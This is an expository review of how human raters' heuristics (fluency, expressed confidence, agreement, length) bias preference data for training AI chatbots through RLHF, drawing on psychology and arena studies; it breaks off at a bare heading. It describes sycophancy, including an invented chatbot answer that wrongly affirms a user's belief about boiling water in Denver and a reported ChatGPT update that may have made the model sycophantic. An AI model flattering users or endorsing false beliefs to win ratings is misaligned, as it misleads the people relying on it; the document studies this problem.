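# Fluency, confidence and agreement heuristics in human judgment as sources of bias in ratings of AI answers

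## What do raters judge, and when is a judgment biased?

Companies that build AI chatbots rely on human judgments of answers to rank and train their models. A rater is anyone who scores answers or chooses between them, whether a paid annotator or a user who clicks a thumbs-up. Raters often lack the knowledge or time to check whether an answer is true, so they rely on what they can see at once: how easily the text reads, how sure it sounds, whether it agrees with them and how long it is. Psychologists studied most of these tendencies well before chatbots existed. Researchers still disagree about whether the tendencies add up to a fixed human preference for assertive, long-winded and sycophantic answers (ones that tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice), or whether the preference depends on the people, the task and how they are asked.

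For example, a user moving to Denver, about 1,600 metres above sea level, might tell two chatbots that water boils hotter at altitude, so pasta should need less time there. One replies in two sentences that it is probably the other way round, because water boils at a lower temperature there, and that the pasta may need a bit longer. The other tells the user that they are exactly right, explains over four paragraphs why thin air makes water boil hotter, and adds a table of shortened cooking times. The short answer is correct, but a rater who has forgotten the physics sees a brief, unsure text that contradicts the user next to a thorough, friendly one.

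### From one choice to a trained chatbot

When a rater picks one of two answers, the developer stores the question, both answers and the choice. Many thousands of these records make up the preference data. The developer uses them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that raters would be more likely to choose. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher numbers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

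Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then compared outputs on some 33,000 prompts, which came mainly from OpenAI's customers. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and to save money OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. That result depends on the raters' own standard, which is in question here, but InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

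RLHF is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), places it between imitation of example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check. AI judges now supply some of the preference data, but leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive asset. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer can be incorrect, since raters only pick the one they prefer among those shown. The record of the pasta comparison includes the rater's choice but not the reasons for it or whether the chosen answer was true.

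### Heuristics and cues

A developer who asks a rater which answer is better wants a judgment of accuracy and usefulness, but the rater may answer an easier question instead. In a 2002 Nobel lecture, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this attribute substitution. A person who has to assess an attribute that is hard to judge (the target attribute) assesses a related one that comes to mind more readily, and does not notice the swap. A heuristic, in this sense, is a judgment made by such a substitution.

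Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested the idea strictly in an experiment about a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., whom they described as orderly, rather dull and fond of tidy systems. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another estimated how many students each field had. A third group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in each. The researchers had written the sketch to fit the smaller fields and told the third group that it was based on old personality tests of doubtful worth, so it was sensible to rank the fields by size. The likelihood rankings instead matched the resemblance rankings almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97.

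A cue is an observable feature that a person takes as a sign of something else. Kahneman's example is the blur of a distant mountain. Blur does increase with distance, so it is a fair guide, but people who rely on it overestimate distance in fog and underestimate it on clear days. Cue validity is how well a cue tracks what it stands for in a given setting. Length and confidence may have decent validity when people write the answers, because a person needs some knowledge to write a long, confident answer, but a language model can write one about anything.

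Raters may substitute an easier judgment for factual accuracy because checking facts takes effort. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in model outputs, and asked other crowdworkers to give the same outputs an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it far less. Agreement between crowdworkers was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also included outputs that a model had written for a different prompt. These outputs were off topic but no less true, and the instructions said to judge truth regardless of the request, yet crowdworkers reported more factual errors in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers form a quick overall impression, which then influences their specific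 judgments.

### A choice model with a bias term

The standard description of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 to turn wins and losses into ratings. With one extra term it can represent a cue:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(q_A − q_B + b(x_A − x_B))

Here q is the quality of each answer and x is the amount of some cue in it, such as a confident tone. The coefficient b is the weight raters give the cue beyond quality. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability, and zero into one half.

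Suppose the two answers are equally good, so q_A − q_B = 0, and A has one more unit of the cue than B. If b is 0, raters split evenly. If b is 0.3, they choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.3)), or about 0.57. The cue multiplies the odds of choosing A by e^0.3, an increase of about 35%.

The effects of several cues can add up. If raters would choose the correct pasta answer 70% of the time when style played no part, the quality gap would be 0.85 on the model's scale. If the wrong answer has one more unit each of length, confidence and agreement, and each cue has a weight of 0.3, the cues together reduce that gap by 0.9. The correct answer then wins slightly under 49% of the votes.

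A value near 0.3 is realistic. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for length, headings, bold type and lists to the site's Bradley–Terry ranking and found that length had the largest effect (*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*). A later analysis, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, put the coefficient for length at 0.238, which means that a difference of one standard deviation (a typical spread) in relative length turns an even split into 56 to 44. The style-adjusted ranking has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

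The estimated effect of a feature depends on which other features the regression includes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government arena. Considered alone, each standard deviation increase in bold type was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% when the regression also included headings, lists, emoji and code blocks, and to 11% when it added length and language features. The figure for length itself was 8%, which shifts an even contest only to about 52 to 48. Longer answers tend to have more bold type and more lists, so a regression on ordinary votes cannot cleanly separate the effects of these features on voters.

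A positive coefficient from an arena does not establish a bias either. These regressions control for each model's average strength (q), but not for the quality of each answer. If a model's longer answers are also its more complete ones, the length coefficient includes the effect of completeness. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method, and the French data support the concern. Adjusting for style and language moved 36 of 116 models by ten ranks or more, but Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that the adjusted ranking matched capability on outside benchmarks any better. An experiment that changes the cue but keeps the content the same avoids this problem.

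For agreement, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define rater bias on the same log-odds scale. They take a question that contains a false belief, pair answers that endorse the belief with answers that correct it, convert the share of raters who prefer the endorsing answer in each pair into log-odds, and average over the pairs. A positive average is a tilt towards agreement. Counting majorities can give a different result. If the endorsing answer wins 60% of the votes in nine pairs and 1% in a tenth, it wins most of the pairs and 54% of all votes, but the average log-odds are −0.09 because the tenth pair's log-odds outweigh those of the other nine combined.

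### Bias and taste

Some readers like a warm tone, or want background along with the answer. These are legitimate tastes about what an answer should offer, and they belong inside q in the equation. Here, a rater is biased when the warm tone or extra detail makes a false claim seem true or a weak argument seem strong. A user who enjoys the flattering pasta answer makes a mistake only if they also believe it and cook by its table.

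Researchers cannot tell these two people apart from the choice alone, so they need other evidence. They can ask raters whether a statement is true and compare the replies with those of someone who has checked. Hosking and colleagues did this with outputs from models instructed to write more or less assertively. Because the instruction might itself change how many errors an output contained, the researchers carefully annotated 300 examples for each error type and compared the crowdworkers' annotations with their own. Crowdworkers missed more of the factual errors in assertive text, which a taste for assertive prose cannot explain. Another test follows from Kahneman's remark that people who notice a substitution correct their judgment or drop it. If a rater learns that the long answer was wrong and wants to change their vote, the original judgment was biased, whereas a rater who still prefers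 that answer has a taste for it.

Agreement needs the same care, since a chatbot should agree with a user who is correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore label each user claim before they score the reply. Claims can be valid, invalid, contested, unsupported, a matter of faith or values, or a personal experience that nobody else can verify. They count agreement as sycophantic only where the claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. Researchers who count all agreement as sycophantic will misclassify many replies that are simply helpful.

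Whether a judgment is biased also depends on the developer's instructions. If the task is to pick the more accurate answer, a rater who knowingly picks the more charming one instead has produced a wrong label, even though a taste for charm is harmless.

### First-person and third-party raters

It matters whether the rater asked the question. The user who wrote about Denver is a first-person rater, someone who judges answers to their own question. This user held the mistaken belief and feels a little embarrassed to be corrected. An annotator who reads the exchange later is a third-party rater, who has no personal stake in whether the user understood the physics.

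InstructGPT's contractors were mostly third-party raters and could not see the setting in which a customer would use the output. ChatGPT's users are first-person raters. An April 2025 update used their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal, which OpenAI later listed among the changes that may together have made the model sycophantic. Some arrangements fall in between. For one of Anthropic's public datasets, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) collected ratings of the same conversations from the people who had held them and from three outsiders told to judge as if they were the users. Role-play like this can capture what a user would probably find helpful, but it is less likely to reproduce the user's pride.

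Shapira and colleagues describe two ways a rater might come to reward agreement with the user. The rater may favour answers that seem supportive of the user, without sharing the user's belief, or may favour answers that match the rater's own belief. For example, an annotator who shares a user's false belief that water boils hotter in Denver will choose the wrong answer without trying to please anyone. Users who rate answers to their own questions always share the beliefs behind those questions, whereas separate annotators share them only some of the time. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that first-person ratings produce more sycophantic reward models than third-party ratings do, but they have not tested this. Comparing an existing dataset of each kind would not settle the question, because such datasets also differ in their questions and instructions. Having both kinds of rater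 judge the same answers would be a much better test.

### Effect sizes and stability

Psychologists who run experiments on these cues usually report Cohen's d rather than b. Cohen's d is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each group. If a confident version of an answer averages 5.2 on a seven-point scale, a hesitant version averages 4.8, and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the confident version would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the hesitant one about 61% of the time. Jacob Cohen suggested 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as rough marks for small, medium and large effects.

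A common conversion multiplies log-odds by 0.55, which puts b = 0.3 at a d of about 0.17, below the usual threshold for a small effect. That threshold is a poor guide here because even a slight bias can matter over many choices. A split of 57% to 43% between equally good answers could easily be luck in 100 choices but not in 10,000, and a reward model trained on that many has a clear pattern to learn. Comparisons between studies also need some caution, because Cohen's d divides by the spread of the ratings, whereas the arena figures are per standard deviation of the cue. Either number will also grow if an experimenter exaggerates the confidence of the confident version.

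A bias is stable if it keeps the same direction, and stays large enough to matter, across populations, tasks and time. The best evidence would come from experiments that vary one cue while holding the content fixed, then repeat the comparison with raters in other countries and languages, with experts, on other kinds of question, and with the same people later. A stable bias could vary considerably in size, but a change of direction would be stronger evidence against stability, and preference data contain at least one possible example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at cases where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one in Chatbot Arena, by 23 percentage points, but slightly more often the less agreeable one in a dataset from annotators in five countries. Those datasets differ in much besides nationality, so the reversal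 is more a reason to run controlled tests than proof that the bias is unstable.

A rater can have a constant bias even if their choices are unstable over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. That figure measures the noise in their judgments, not their bias. A rater with a constant bias b of 0.3 towards a cue, choosing afresh each time between equally good answers, would repeat the earlier choice only 51% of the time.

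Pooled votes also don't show how a bias is spread among raters. A split of 57 to 43 can arise if every rater has a b of 0.3, or if seven in ten ignore the cue and the other three have a b of 1. We can distinguish these cases only with repeated choices from the same raters. In the second case, a developer could remove the bias by retraining or replacing the biased minority, but in the first there are no unbiased raters to rely on.

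## Why do easily processed statements seem truer?

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to perceive or understand something. People tend to judge a statement truer when it is easy to process, even if the ease comes from something unrelated to its truth, such as having read it two weeks earlier. Psychologists have found this effect many times with repeated statements. The evidence that clear print, simple sentences or a neat turn of phrase has the same effect is much weaker. This difference in evidence matters for AI answers because a rater usually reads an answer only once.

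Psychologists distinguish perceptual fluency, how easily the words can be made out, from conceptual fluency, how easily their meaning can be understood. *Fluency, prediction and motivation*, a paper on aesthetic judgment, explains that they also distinguish absolute fluency, how easy a sentence is in itself, from relative fluency, how easy it is compared with something else. Among the sources of perceptual fluency, Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list the contrast between text and background, the legibility of handwriting and fonts, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. Chatbots mostly produce clean type on a plain screen, so answers from two of them are likely to differ more in conceptual fluency, through their vocabulary, sentence structure and order of explanation.

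### From a feeling of ease to a judgment

Suppose the user who is moving to Denver reads that thin air makes water boil hotter. The sentence is short and the words are common, so it is easy to read, and the user faintly feels that ease and attributes it to the sentence itself. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024), people are more sensitive to their feelings than to the source of those feelings. They therefore seldom ask whether a claim was easy to process because the argument was sound or because they had heard it before. A user who wants to know whether the sentence is true takes the ease as a sign that it is.

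The same feeling of ease can also affect other judgments, such as how much people like something. Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz (1998), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on affective judgments*, asked people how pretty or likeable they found simple images. They made some images easier to perceive by showing a matching image first, raising the contrast or leaving the image on screen for longer. Each change made people like the images more.

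How people interpret ease depends partly on what they believe about their own minds. Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014), in *When Fluency Signals Truth*, describe an experiment in which participants recalled childhood events after the experimenters had influenced whether they thought happy or unhappy events were harder to remember. The ease of remembering affected how participants rated their childhood, but the effect depended on which belief they held. People also rely on how easily examples come to mind when they rate their own assertiveness, but they stop doing so once they can attribute that ease to something unrelated.

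People probably learn to treat ease as a sign of truth because the two often go together. A coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one, and people are more likely to repeat true statements than false ones. The psychologist Christian Unkelbach proposed this explanation and found support for it by having participants practise on easy but false statements, after which they tended to judge easy statements false. Ease misleads people when something other than truth makes a statement easy to process.

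### Repetition and the illusory truth effect

Repetition is the best-documented source of misleading ease. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave students 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, held two weeks apart. The statements covered politics, sports, the arts and other subjects, and few students were likely to know whether any of them was true. One false statement was that only technically advanced societies have divorce. The students rated how certain they were that each statement was true or false. Some statements appeared in all three sessions and others in only one. Over the sessions, students became more confident that the repeated statements were true, whether or not they were, while their ratings of the others did not change.

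Repeated statements tend to seem truer, which researchers now call the illusory truth effect. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined 51 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.39 between ratings of the same statement at its first and second appearance, and d = 0.53 between repeated and new statements in the same test. One reason for the larger figure may be that new statements seem less true when they appear among familiar ones.

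A much larger analysis published in February 2026, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The researchers had reason to suspect that the published record overstated the effect, since an earlier review had found statistically significant results in 96% of studies. In their own data, small, imprecise studies reported larger effects than big ones, as one would expect if small studies with null results tend to stay unpublished. After correcting for this, they estimated the effect at g = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44 (Hedges' g is nearly the same as Cohen's d). At that size, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60% of the time.

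The illusory truth effect appears in many settings. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* cites experiments with trivia, consumer testimonials, opinions and false news stories, with minutes, weeks or months between readings. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed participants trivia statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising with repetition. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference in the effect between true and false statements, written and spoken statements, or laboratory and online studies. Rewording a statement while keeping its meaning did not weaken the effect.

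The effect of repetition on perceived truth depends heavily on what people do when they first read a statement. The effect was 0.47 among participants who read passively and 0.42 among those who did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each statement was. Among those who judged each statement's truth at first reading, it was only 0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. Specific signs that a particular statement was false, such as corrections, unreliable sources and phrases like "it is unlikely that", on average reversed the effect, so that repeated statements seemed less true than new ones. News headlines produced an effect of only 0.17, perhaps because readers are more wary of them than of trivia.

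### Familiarity, fluency or links in memory

Researchers agree that repetition raises perceived truth but disagree about why. Most favour the fluency account, in which a statement takes less effort to read the second time and the reader mistakes that ease for a sign of truth. In an older and simpler account, the reader recognises the statement as something they have heard before and concludes that it must be at least partly true. *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021) cites evidence that believing a statement is repeated may matter more than whether it is.

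Both accounts imply that the effect should fade over weeks, because familiarity and ease both fade. But on the fluency account, people may also correct for the feeling of ease shortly after the first reading, when they can readily see where it comes from. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week. Once they controlled for other differences between the studies, the only significant contrast was that the effect was smaller later the same day than later the same week. Neither simple fading nor simple correction fits that pattern well.

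Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, proposed a third account, in which people judge a statement by what it connects to in memory. For example, most people don't know whether the alloy Zirkalloy lets neutrons through easily. Reading that it does links the alloy to neutrons, so when they read the statement again, its parts already fit together. In this account, that coherence makes the statement seem true. Unkelbach and Rom supported the idea with five experiments, in one of which people judged new statements truer when those statements shared references with earlier ones. Zhou and Ding (2025), in *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements*, extended the effect to statements that people could infer from earlier ones.

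These findings are evidence against any account that requires readers to recognise the exact statement. They are weaker evidence against the fluency account, because people also find it easier to understand a new statement about concepts they have just linked. The two accounts overlap so much that Ye and colleagues describe them as not mutually exclusive.

Other explanations start from belief or mood. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that people believe every idea as they take it in and must later make an effort to disbelieve it. *Illusory implications* (2025) contrasts this view with accounts based on ease or familiarity. If Gilbert is right, judging truth at the first reading should help because it prompts the effort to disbelieve straight away. It does help, but the fluency and referential accounts can explain the same result. Mood is easier to rule out. Repetition might work by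 making a statement feel pleasant, but Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) found in three studies that positivity could raise judged truth but did not explain the effect of repetition.

If ease of processing itself causes the effect, clear writing should make a claim in an AI answer more believable at first reading, but it should not if the cause is recognition or stored links. Researchers can test this by varying how easy a statement is to process without repeating it.

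### Ease without repetition

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) used text colour to vary how easy statements were to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements that placed a city in a country, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stood out against the white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. Students judged the statements true more often when the colour was easy to read. The effect was small (d = 0.13), about a third of the current estimate for the effect of repetition.

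Later studies have cast doubt on this result. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) tested a refined version of the idea, in which ease of reading matters most when it is surprising, for example when a clear statement follows several faint ones. In two online studies, neither contrast nor surprise affected judgments of truth, even though participants read the high-contrast statements faster, which showed that the colour change had made reading easier. After combining their data with published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

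AI answers differ in sentence structure, which Schmidt and Heck (2024) studied in *The relevance of syntactic complexity for truth judgments* by writing simple and complex versions of trivia statements. In their first two experiments, repetition made statements seem truer, as usual, but simpler sentences did not, even though participants read them faster. In a third experiment, with better-matched statements of equal length, people judged the simple versions true slightly more often.

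The fluency account could still explain the first two results if participants noticed that a sentence was hard because of its grammar and discounted that difficulty. Schmidt and Heck tested this in the third experiment by varying how noticeable the complexity was, and it made no difference. Schmidt (2025) argues more broadly in the thesis *The Repetition-Based Truth Effect* that if researchers count an effect as evidence that people relied on ease, and a null result as evidence that people discounted it, then no result can count against the theory.

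Rhyme produced a larger difference. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, chose 30 rhyming aphorisms that were unfamiliar to a pilot group and made two non-rhyming versions of each by replacing one word with a synonym. "Woes unite foes" became "Woes unite enemies" and "Misfortunes unite foes". Sixty students each read one version of every aphorism and rated how accurately it described human behaviour. On a nine-point scale, the rhyming versions averaged 6.38 and the two altered versions 5.15 and 5.33. Afterwards, all 60 denied believing that rhyming aphorisms are more accurate. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, reported that the advantage of rhyme shrank when they cautioned participants to separate an aphorism's poetic qualities from its meaning.

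McGlone and Tofighbakhsh suggested in the later paper that rhyme works by making a statement easier to process. Their earlier data give that explanation little support, because the students found all three versions about equally easy to understand, with averages between 6.83 and 7.11. Readers may have just liked the rhymes, and they had proposed in the earlier paper that people treat beauty as a sign of truth. Some of the altered versions are also clumsy, such as "Great spenders are bad loaners" for "Great spenders are bad lenders" and "Fear encourages sharp listening" for "Fear encourages a sharp ear". The pilot group confirmed that the versions meant the same, but not that they were equally well phrased. The experiment is therefore good evidence that phrasing can affect perceived accuracy, but weaker evidence that ease is the reason.

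### Long words, polished lectures and awkward fonts

Ease of reading can also affect what people think of a writer, or of their own understanding. In 2006 the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer took essays by university applicants and replaced many of the words with longer synonyms. Readers thought less of the applicants whose essays had the longer words. This goes against the common belief that long words impress people, and it suggests that a chatbot gains little from using them needlessly. Oppenheimer's readers were judging the writers, though, and people can think poorly of a writer without disbelieving a particular claim.

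In 2013, Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students a video of an instructor who either spoke smoothly and looked at the audience or read haltingly from notes. The script was the same in both versions. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember more, but on a test they remembered about as much as the others.

If ease makes people less careful, difficulty might make them more careful. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues reported that students did better on trick questions when the questions were printed in a hard-to-read font. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and students have to work out the price of the ball. The intuitive answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Alter and colleagues argued that students took the effort of reading as a sign that the task was hard, and so thought again.

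The finding became well known, but other researchers failed to replicate it. In 2015, Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled the original data with data from later replication attempts and found that the hard-to-read font did not help people solve the problems. By contrast, Ye and colleagues still found the illusory truth effect after correcting nearly five decades of studies for missing null results.

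The failure of the font result is not evidence against the illusory truth effect, because Alter and colleagues needed a longer chain of events, in which difficulty prompts careful reasoning that then finds the right answer. But the failure does resemble the results for colour contrast and sentence structure, where researchers slowed people's reading and usually found little or no change in their judgments. It also leaves developers with no good reason to expect better judgments from showing raters the answers in an ugly typeface.

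### One answer and two answers

Raters may have already encountered a claim before they read it in an answer. The Denver user typed that water boils hotter at altitude, and the flattering answer repeats the claim. Many raters will also have heard a popular misconception long before a chatbot states it. Answers repeat themselves too, for instance by restating an opening claim in a closing summary, and in Ye and colleagues' data a reworded claim gained at least as much from repetition as an exact copy. Repetition therefore gives wrong answers that echo the user or common opinion an advantage over correct answers that say something new. These points extrapolate from experiments with single trivia statements, but the effect of repetition is the best-supported part of this research.

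What people do when they first read an AI answer should also affect how true its claims seem later. An annotator who checks each claim while reading is doing the kind of checking that nearly removed the effect in the trivia experiments. A user who skims the answer is closer to the passive readers. If that user sees a claim again later, from the same chatbot or another one, it may seem truer than it did the first time. A thumbs-up recorded at the first reading would miss this delayed effect.

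The results for contrast and sentence structure give much less reason for concern about a single well-written answer, but Carpenter's result is more worrying. When users ask a chatbot to explain something, they probably judge the explanation partly by how well they feel they understand it. A smooth explanation could therefore earn a high score without teaching them more than a rougher one. A developer could check this by giving users a short test after they rate the explanation.

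Fluency has less influence when a rater compares two answers that read equally well. In the choice model, a cue affects the choice only through the difference between the answers, x_A − x_B. If both are equally easy to read, that difference is zero, and fluency has no effect however large b is. The rater may still trust both answers more than they deserve. A developer who asks for separate scores from 1 to 7 would see both scores rise, but one who records only the choice would not detect this excess trust.

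People may need a contrast to notice ease. Dechêne's group reported in 2009 that repeated statements seemed truer only when participants saw them mixed with new ones. Ye and colleagues could not confirm that pattern, because only five of their 366 effect sizes came from designs in which separate groups judged repeated and new statements. Those five averaged 0.17, with an inconclusively wide confidence interval of −0.28 to 0.61. If Dechêne's group is right, a difference in fluency between two answers has more influence when raters compare them side by side than when they rate each one alone.

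Two AI answers may differ in how easy they are to read when one model writes plainly and the other relies on jargon, or when one writes poorly in the user's language. If the effect were as large as in the original colour experiment, the common conversion would turn a d of 0.13 into a b of about 0.24, enough to shift an even split to about 56 to 44. This is a rough upper guide, because the colour result has held up poorly in later studies. Some of this shift would not be bias, since an answer that people can understand is more useful than one they cannot.

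Even when two answers are equally easy to process, ease could distort ratings if it makes raters worse at telling true claims from false ones. Repetition might make people more inclined to answer "true", or it might make them less able to distinguish true statements from false ones. Schmidt compared statistical models of these two possibilities and found more support for the second, although the first may still describe the effect under some conditions. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, which modelled both answers and response times, found a bias towards "true" in a first experiment with 75 participants, so the question is open.

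In the choice model, a tilt adds to b, whereas blurring shrinks the perceived gap in quality, q_A − q_B. If familiar claims in both pasta answers halved the gap that raters perceived, the correct answer's share would fall from 70% to about 60%. An analyst would still find no preference for the more fluent answer.

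## Why are confident speakers believed?

Most people would rather take advice from someone who sounds sure than from someone who hesitates. The confidence heuristic is the habit of treating a speaker's expressed confidence as a sign of knowledge or accuracy. Confidence can be a better guide than rhyme or easy-to-read print, because people usually sound surer when they know more. It becomes a poor guide when speakers benefit from sounding sure regardless of how much they know. Listeners can correct for this if they learn who was right, but they often never find out.

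### Shared interests and honest confidence

Thomas and McFadyen introduced the term "confidence heuristic" in 1995 in a paper on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, illustrate the idea with two friends, Ava and Ben, who are choosing between two restaurants. Ava's sister has eaten at both and found one much better, while Ben knows nothing about either. Both friends would prefer the better restaurant, but they would rather eat together at the worse one than fail to agree and miss the meal. Ben should go along with Ava if he notices that she sounds surer than he feels, even if she never mentions her sister.

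Thomas and McFadyen proved that two people who want the same outcome reliably settle on the option that is best for both if speakers express confidence in proportion to the strength of their evidence and listeners find confident messages more persuasive. Relying on confidence is most useful when people can't easily put their evidence into words, for example when they have to explain why one face resembles another.

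A short calculation shows why it makes sense to follow the more confident speaker. Suppose Ava and Ben disagree about a question with two possible answers, which were equally likely beforehand. Ava's evidence points to the right answer with probability p_A and Ben's, independently, with probability p_B. The odds that Ava is right are then

[p_A / (1 − p_A)] ÷ [p_B / (1 − p_B)]

These odds are above 1 whenever p_A is greater than p_B. If Ava's evidence is right 90% of the time and Ben's 60%, the odds are 9 ÷ 1.5, or 6 to 1 in Ava's favour, a probability of about 86%. A third person who knew only the two opinions and these probabilities would have the best chance of being right by siding with Ava. A rater choosing between two conflicting answers is in the same position, but siding with the more confident source works only if both sources are well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence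 matches how often they are right.

Speakers have less reason to be honest when their interests differ from the listener's. A used-car dealer who promises that a car will last five more years may know it well, but gains from the sale even if the car breaks down in a month. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that take no money or effort to send. If a dealer with a bad car can sound as sure as a dealer with a good one, both will sound sure, and a sensible buyer will ignore their confidence.

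Concern for reputation only partly solves this problem. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) analysed an expert who wants to seem well informed and whose audience later compares the expert's report with what happened. Such an expert usually benefits from not reporting the evidence exactly, and in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the audience learns only part of what the expert knows. People may be more honest than this theory predicts. In a laboratory test by Debrah Meloso and colleagues, a large share of reports were truthful even when honesty was not in the reporter's interest. The people judging the reports also mistook accuracy for honesty and gave it too much credit, which gave reporters less reason to mislead them.

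### Are better-informed people more persuasive?

Pulford and colleagues tested both of Thomas and McFadyen's assumptions with pairs of students. In the first experiment, 56 students imagined that two witnesses had each helped make a composite picture of a crime suspect. Both members of a pair saw the same nine photographs, but each had a different composite that the other could not see. On most trials, one composite closely resembled one of the faces and the other resembled none. The students could talk for two minutes before writing down which face they chose. Each earned 40p if both chose the right face, 20p if both chose the same wrong face and nothing if they disagreed.

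In a pilot study, people working alone picked the right face 73% of the time with a good composite and 7% with a poor one. After talking to a partner who had the good composite, students with the poor one picked the right face 60% of the time. Pairs settled on the better-informed partner's choice in 61% of trials and the other partner's in 32%. Students were also more confident when they had good evidence, averaging 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 57 when they had poor evidence. They rated their confidence after the discussion, so partners had probably already influenced each other's ratings.

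The second experiment replaced the faces with simple shapes. Students had to decide which of two shapes was closer in size to a target, and one partner's target made the answer much easier to see. The better-informed partner now prevailed on 86% of trials and the other on 8%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, since there were only two options. Based on the pilot results, two partners who never spoke would both have chosen the right shape about 48% of the time, which is still well below 86%.

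A third experiment compared pairs who talked face to face with pairs who exchanged instant messages from separate rooms. The better-informed partner prevailed on about 85% of trials, with no reliable difference between speech and text. People evidently don't need to hear a firm voice or see a steady gaze to tell who knows more. They may partly rely on who answers first. Students suggested an answer first on 73% of the trials when they had the better evidence, and those who went first more often also persuaded their partners more often, even when their own evidence was weak. A chatbot can answer almost any question within seconds, so a prompt reply from one is a much weaker sign of good evidence than one from a person.

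These experiments are better evidence for the heuristic as a whole than for the effect of confidence alone. Pulford and colleagues varied the strength of the evidence and let confidence follow from it, so the better-informed partner may also have been persuasive because they gave better reasons. Students could easily give reasons when judging faces, where they discussed ears, eyebrows and earrings. This explanation is less likely for the shapes, because many conversations in the third experiment were little more than "A?" and "Yeah". In that experiment, students with weak evidence were more persuasive if they had dominant personalities, which hints at how the heuristic can go wrong.

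In *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions* (2025), Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman later gave partners a reason to deceive each other. They used the same kind of shapes with 110 students, but a student could win £60 by being the only one to choose the right shape, compared with £30 each if both chose it. The better-informed partner offered the right answer first on 63% of trials, held back on 31% and opened with a lie on 6%. When that partner was honest from the start, 80% of the other students also chose the right shape, while 81% chose the wrong one when the partner opened with a lie and stuck to it. There were only about 50 such lies, but listeners apparently followed confident liars about as readily as honest speakers. The liars earned an average of 54, compared with 36 for those who were honest from the start.

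### The overconfident adviser

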